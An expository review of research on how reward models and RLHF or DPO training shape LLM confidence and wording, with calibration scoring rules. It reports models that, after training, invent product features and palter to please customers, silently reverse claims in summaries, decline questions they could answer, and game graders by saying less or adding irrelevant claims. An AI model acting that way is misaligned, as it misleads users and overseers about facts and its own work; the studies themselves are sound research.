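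*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people had a small bias against expressions of doubt but did not favor emphatic certainty. It examined several collections of human comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model, the model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Phrases expressing doubt were less common in the answers people chose than in the ones they rejected (4.47% compared with 5.02%). Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly less common in the chosen answers (2.72% compared with 2.95%).

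The reward model trained on those comparisons showed a much clearer pattern. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. None of the openings included an answer, so the scores reflect wording alone.

Penalizing doubt is enough to produce overstatement, even if the model never writes "certainly", because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

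Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one that led a standard ranking. A good reward model should score plain right answers highest, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, then plain wrong answers. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

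A rater who can't check an answer may also have good reason to mark it down for hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that, in the experiment on an AI partner's wrong turns, hedging lowered by 17 points how likely people thought those turns were to be correct. The lower estimates were justified because the turns were wrong. But a developer who turns such judgments into rewards, hoping to reduce errors, may teach the model to drop its hedges instead.

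Some automated raters instead favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined GPT-4V's ratings of answers about images. Among pairs of answers similar in length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. "Appears to be" and its variants occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. A model trained on these ratings could learn to hedge more even when it had no reason for doubt.

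### When training raises both claims and weasel words

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth. In the main test, an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has a feature table that may be incomplete.

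The researchers controlled what the table said about whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, then counted how often the assistant said it did. The figures for Llama-3-8B are percentages.

| What the table said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

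The middle row is the clearest case of strength inflation, because the assistant had no information and RLHF still made it four times as likely to give a definite yes. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim. RLHF mainly weakened the link between those probabilities and what the assistant told customers, so confusion about the products doesn't fully explain the change.

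Another model, o3-mini, checked the answers for four kinds of misleading language. Unverified claims are made without evidence. Weasel words avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help in some cases". Paltering uses true statements to mislead, and empty rhetoric lacks substance. The table gives the reported increases after RLHF, in percent, on the shopping test and two others.

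| | Shopping | Varied assistant roles | Political topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |

Training increased both bold claims and vague ones, and either can please a customer who has no way to check. "This phone supports 5G" gives the customer the answer they hoped for, and "many users find the connection excellent" suggests it without committing to anything. Neither answer depends on the data in the assistant's table. A developer who only counted hedges could conclude from the vague answer that the model had become more careful.

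The models that developers use in place of human raters may also fail to penalize vague language. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports miscalibration rates above 50% for vagueness in these models.

In the shopping test, purchases were clearly worse when the model, after RLHF, paltered or made unverified claims, such as inventing a product feature. Weasel words had no measurable effect.

The size of these effects may not carry over to other models. The shopping test gives the assistant an unusually strong incentive to mislead, and the increases were much smaller elsewhere. People also disagreed widely about what counts as misleading language, although o3-mini matched the majority's label 70% to 90% of the time. But Liang and colleagues compared the same models before and after training, so their results are better evidence about RLHF than a comparison of unrelated models would be.

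### Models that decline or weaken claims

Some finished models often decline to answer, which suggests that training doesn't always reward confident answers. On the ordinary version of SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2% of the questions, compared with 2.6% for the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was right slightly less often (16.0% compared with 20.6%) and wrong far less often (20.8% compared with 76.8%). OpenAI released it anyway, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a developer from choosing a more cautious model.

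When told that there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, a little more than o4-mini. On the ordinary test, it had left some questions unanswered that it could have answered correctly.

Models' hedges still have some connection to their errors. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones, which a model trained only to sound sure would not do.

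Training can also make a model understate what a source says. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical apart from the central claim. The claim in one version agreed with what models generally treat as true, and the claim in the other contradicted it. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 versions of various models to summarize the documents and had another model check whether each summary reported the claim.

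Every model summarized the agreeable documents more faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap. Some summaries weakened "confirmed" to "alleges", and some models refused to summarize the document. Other summaries reversed the claim without saying so, which leaves the reader believing the study found the opposite.

The researchers traced the change through the training of several open models. It grew most during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table shows, in percent, how the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 summarized unwelcome claims on safety-related topics before and after DPO.

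| Summary | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9 | 36.3 |
| Claim weakened | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Claim silently reversed | 6.2 | 46.9 |

DPO added few hedges here. Most of the new errors were confident claims that the document didn't make. A summary that changed "the study confirmed that the treatment works" to "the study found that the treatment does not work" might be closer to the truth about the treatment, but it would misreport what the study found.

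The pattern was different for 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models summarized between 37.2% and 45.7% of these posts unfaithfully, mostly by weakening the claims and almost never by reversing them. Zahraei and colleagues attribute the difference to the posts' less authoritative style.

To test whether the preference data contributed to the gap, the researchers rebuilt the pairs so that faithful summaries of unwelcome claims were preferred. Repeating DPO with the new pairs cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points, which shows that the choice of preferred answers causes part of it. The result doesn't show that DPO is worse than other methods, because other methods might have the same effect when used with the same pairs.

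An instruction to avoid adding opinions helped most models but made five of fifteen worse. Without the instruction, one of those five often reported the claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction discouraged the disclaimer, and the model's faithfulness on socially sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points. A user who wants an accurate account of a doubtful source will probably do better by asking for the claim first and the model's objections afterwards.

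### Which links experiments support

The explanations have very different kinds of support:

| Proposed link | Support |
|---|---|
| Facts seen once lead to errors in pretrained models | A proof under simplified conditions |
| Popular simplifications lead models to omit exceptions | An inference from experiments on small models |
| Rewarding only correct answers makes models guess | Training experiments on small models |
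| Giving ranges no credit makes models invent digits | Arithmetic, with no training experiment |
| Accuracy rankings make developers choose models that guess | Argument, with GPT-5-mini as a counterexample |
| Reward models penalize hedges | Direct tests of several reward models |
| Training for user satisfaction increases unsupported claims | A before-and-after comparison of small models |
| Preference data can make summaries less faithful | A training experiment with altered preferences |
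| Training causes scope inflation or causal upgrades | No direct test in these studies |

Writers often combine several of these links into one explanation. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF makes models speak confidently without grounds because raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalize admissions of doubt. The essay reports no training experiment. Its account fits the shopping assistant well, but the human comparisons contained only a slight bias against doubt, and a rater like GPT-4V would push a model towards more hedging.

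Whether training rewards overstatement therefore depends on who or what rates the answers. Developers can check their reward model before training by having it score a correct answer and a wrong one, each with and without a hedge. If the unhedged version scores higher in both cases, the reward model favors confident wording regardless of accuracy.

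## Training a model to match its wording to the evidence

A developer whose reward model favors confident wording can try a different reward. The developer must then decide what to reward, whether to score the whole answer or each claim, and what will do the grading.

Suppose a model writes, "The museum opened in 1893, and its free evenings made local teenagers healthier." A reward for truth would increase by a point if the date is right. If the model also said it was 70% sure of the date, a reward for stated confidence would depend on how well that figure matched the outcome. A reward for specificity would be higher for "1893" than for "the 1890s" when both are true. A reward for scope would depend on whether the study behind the health claim covered local teenagers in general or only the forty who filled in a survey.

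A single score for the whole sentence combines the date with the health claim, so training may discourage the correct claim along with the faulty one. Scoring each claim separately avoids this but requires a grader that can judge both. A program can match "1893" with a reference answer, but a person or model must compare the health claim with the original study to judge its scope. Most research has rewarded truth and stated confidence, which are easier to grade.

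### Scoring a stated probability

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually hold. The best-known example is the Brier score,

(*q* − *a*)²

where *q* is the stated probability and *a* is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it states 70% confidence, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 90% or 50% raises the expected score to 0.25. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the stated chance is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², so any gap between *q* and *p* makes it worse.

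The rule fails without the square. If the penalty is the plain difference between *q* and *a*, the average penalty is 0.42 for saying "70%" and only 0.30 for saying "100%". A model trained on that penalty would learn to sound certain of anything more likely than not.

### Scoring a numerical range

For a range from *L* to *U* that should contain the truth with probability 1 − *α*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, use the Winkler interval score:

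(*U* − *L*) + (2/*α*) × (distance from the range to the truth)

The distance is zero if the truth is inside the range, and lower scores are again better. Suppose that, given a model's evidence, a library is equally likely to hold any number of books between 30,000 and 50,000. The model has to give a 90% range, so *α* is 0.1 and each book by which the range misses the true number adds 20 points to the score.

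| Range | Score if there are 41,000 books | Score if there are 44,000 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 to 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 31,000 to 49,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| 38,000 to 42,000 | 4,000 | 44,000 | 68,000 |

The narrow range has the smallest penalty when it contains the truth, but the worst average. The widest range always contains the truth, but its penalty is more than twice that of the middle one. Moving one end outward by one book always adds 1 point to the penalty, and it removes 20 points if the truth lies beyond that end. Widening therefore lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so the best ends are 31,000 and 49,000.

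The score is in the same units as the answer, so in a mixed test a question about national populations would affect the total far more than the one about the library. Epstein and colleagues avoid this by asking for answers as a power of ten. In their tests of small models from 2024 and 2025, the models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time and its 99% ranges 64%, so asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. Widening every range by an amount calculated from other questions brought coverage close to the target and cut the interval score by more than half, without any training.

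*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) trains a model with a reward that depends on how its repeated numerical answers are distributed. After a final width adjustment, the model's 90% ranges missed the intended coverage by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 15 after ordinary supervised training and 42 after training on squared error. Squared error works poorly as a reward here because a model minimizes it by giving the same middle value every time, which leaves too little spread to make a range.

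### Rewarding accuracy and confidence together

The Brier score alone has a loophole, since a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for being right:

reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

If a model has a probability *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer has *p* = 0, so its expected reward is zero.

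Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
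|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for both | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In mathematics, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. The gain came mainly from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its error on the original task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

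The 0.03 is less impressive given the model's AUROC of 0.69 on the same questions. Its confidence matched its accuracy on average but was often similar for right and wrong answers. On unfamiliar tests, confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 points.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues' by a different method. They first stated an error penalty in each prompt and varied it at random, but the trained model's behavior changed little with the penalty, and it declined too many questions even when there was none. They then had the model state a confidence *q*. For every possible penalty, they calculated the reward the model would have received if it answered only when *q* was high enough to make answering worthwhile. After rescaling, the average of these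 rewards is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one.

With this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 39.5% of a set of very hard math problems, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training. Its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, but its AUROC was only 0.71 when it was simply asked for its confidence.

The skill transferred only partly from mathematics to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the small model's AUROC rose from 0.56 before any of this training to 0.70. But the model answered only about 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46, so its confidence remained far too high.

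If a developer doubles the Brier term but leaves the other part of the reward unchanged, a model that states its true chance *p* of being right can expect a reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1). That is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model gains by deliberately failing every question it would probably get wrong.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* confirms the prediction with a small Qwen model. Doubling the term cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest of the questions with missing paragraphs and from 21% to 10% on the hardest, compared with training on correctness alone. On one set of mathematical problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. With rewards of this sort, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would be honest for an impossible problem, but it was giving up on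 problems it could have solved. Comparing its accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained only on correctness reveals this fault.

### Rewarding long answers claim by claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to list the claims in a long answer, each with its own confidence. The reward for the claims is

Σ (*z* − *ε*)

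where *z* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and *ε* is a fixed cost per claim. They set *ε* at 0.6, so a correct claim adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6. Another claim is then worth making only if it is more than 60% likely to be correct. With no cost, the model could add doubtful claims for free. With a cost of 1, even a correct claim earns nothing, and in their tests the model became too cautious and covered less.

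They trained confidence separately, on pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence figures. When they used a single reward for both the claims and the confidence, about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Most claims became correct as training went on, so high confidence was usually rewarded, and differences in the claims themselves obscured the signal about confidence.

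The share of supported claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on a test of long factual answers and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Confidence improved less evenly, with AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.67 on the long answers but falling from 0.69 to 0.68 on biographies. The accuracy figures may overstate the improvement, because the trained model supplied its own list of claims, while a separate program had to extract them from the original model's answers.

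In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write more careful answers. They labeled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, according to how many of its claims a web search supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the model's answer, dropping or softening whatever came from unreliable steps. They trained the model on the labeled reasoning and the rewritten answer. For Qwen3-8B, this raised a combined score for precision and coverage, averaged over five tests, from 65.6 to 69.1. Training the same model to abstain lowered the score to 30.2. Training on the softened sentences is the closest these studies come to training a model's wording, but the score counts supported claims and doesn't measure whether the sentences were softened by the right amount.

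Grading every claim is expensive, so Wu and colleagues tried to learn the confidence of each step in a mathematical solution from the final result alone. Using the lowest step confidence as the confidence of the whole solution separated good steps from bad ones better than multiplying the steps' confidences (AUROC 0.79, compared with 0.74). Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a wrong solution can get a suitably low total while every step looks fairly safe. When the total is the lowest confidence, a total of 11% requires at least one step at 11%. This approach suits proofs, where one mistake usually spoils the result, but a biography has no final result to learn from.

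Independent tests are a reason to be cautious about training on factuality. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained one Llama model with five earlier methods and found no substantial improvement from any of them. The training was shorter than in the original papers, in one case a tenth as long. Liu and Wang's method and Luo and colleagues' method were not among the five.

### Fine-tuning on scientific text

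An approach that takes fewer resources is to train a model on scientific papers, where claims are supposed to match the evidence. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* compared science-tuned models with the general models they came from. Each model wrote 200-word paragraphs on 2,500 scientific concepts, and a program rated how certain the wording sounded from 1 to 6.

The science-tuned models sounded slightly more certain, with a median of 4.87 compared with 4.84, but a smaller share of the claims in their paragraphs was supported. They also assigned lower probability to their own words, typically about 86% per token (a word or part of one) compared with 88%. The paper concludes that tuning teaches the assertive style of scientific writing without the knowledge behind it.

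That explanation is plausible, but the differences are small and vary between models. In the seven matched pairs, five science-tuned models sounded more certain than their originals, four gave their own words lower probability, and only three did both. A word's probability also depends partly on how many other ways there are to phrase the same thing. The results don't support the idea that training on scientific text corrects overstated certainty.

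### How penalizing overstatement can go wrong

A model rewarded only for truth can avoid false claims by becoming vague. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* recommends publishing three figures together: how many claims the evidence supports, how much of the original detail survives, and how much of the detail has support. If the number of supported claims rises while the amount of surviving detail falls sharply, the model is being vague.

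*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model on answers that the researchers had cut only as much as needed to reach a given level of accuracy. At each level, the trained model was at least as informative as the untrained model given the same instruction. The difference was small, so a developer should try a prompt before paying for training.

A model may also learn to put a caveat on every sentence, which average calibration can hide. One check is to ask questions the model always answers correctly, such as the capital of France, and count the hedges before and after training. An increase means the model has learned to hedge regardless of doubt. The choice of scoring rule affects this risk, because two proper rules can both favor stating the model's actual confidence but differ in which mistake they punish more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* found that rules that punished overconfidence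 more heavily generally produced less confident models.

A model can also appear to improve by saying less. Of the five retraining methods, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the model before retraining, but its biographies averaged 0.6 claims instead of 27.6. With another method, FLAME, the model correctly answered 21.5% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted, up from 18.1%, because it declined more of them. Its accuracy over all the questions fell slightly. Reporting the number of claims and the share of questions declined alongside accuracy makes both cases obvious.

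The last danger is that a model learns to satisfy its grader. One method gave a higher reward for more supported claims, even if they were irrelevant to the question, and 36% of its biographies contained irrelevant claims. The other methods that gave long answers had similar rates, so the reward may not have caused the irrelevant claims. Still, removing those claims from the count lowered precision by 4 to 15 points.

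The best way to check an improvement is to grade the answers again with a different judge and different evidence. If the improvement remains, it is more likely to be real. In one comparison, checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and reversed the ranking of the methods. Liu and Wang and Luo and colleagues all used the same checker, VeriScore, for both training and testing, so their results need this check.

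### Beyond right and wrong answers

Most of these methods treat a claim as either right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes a claim almost true. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to give confidence scores within long answers, but it also addresses only factuality.

| Fault | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers and unsupported claims | Training by Damani, Wu, Liu and Wang, Luo and their colleagues |
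| Numerical ranges of the wrong width | Training in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*; correction afterwards by Epstein and colleagues |
| Too much detail | Rewriting claims less specifically, by Jiang and colleagues and in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* |
| Wording that is too certain | Fine-tuning on scientific text, which didn't help |
| Scope inflation and causal upgrades | No test in these studies |
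| Misleading rounding and invented digits | No test in these studies |

The successes in training models to express confidence have involved numerical estimates more than wording. A model that has learned to write "70%" beside a claim may still word the claim too strongly, so a developer would have to test the wording separately.

Liu and Wang's paired answers contained the same claims and differed only in confidence. A developer could use similar pairs to train a model to match the scope of its claims to the evidence. Both answers would draw on the same evidence, but the preferred one would say "Boys from Spartan citizen families began state training at about seven" rather than "Spartans began military training at seven". For the town festival, the better answers would be "about 14,000" for total attendance and "12,847" for tickets sold.

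The pairs would have to include cases where the broader or firmer wording is correct, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer" rather than "Smoking may be linked to lung cancer". Otherwise the model could learn to always prefer the weaker claim. The grading sheet for long answers would suit the test because it records claims that are too weak as well as those that are too strong.
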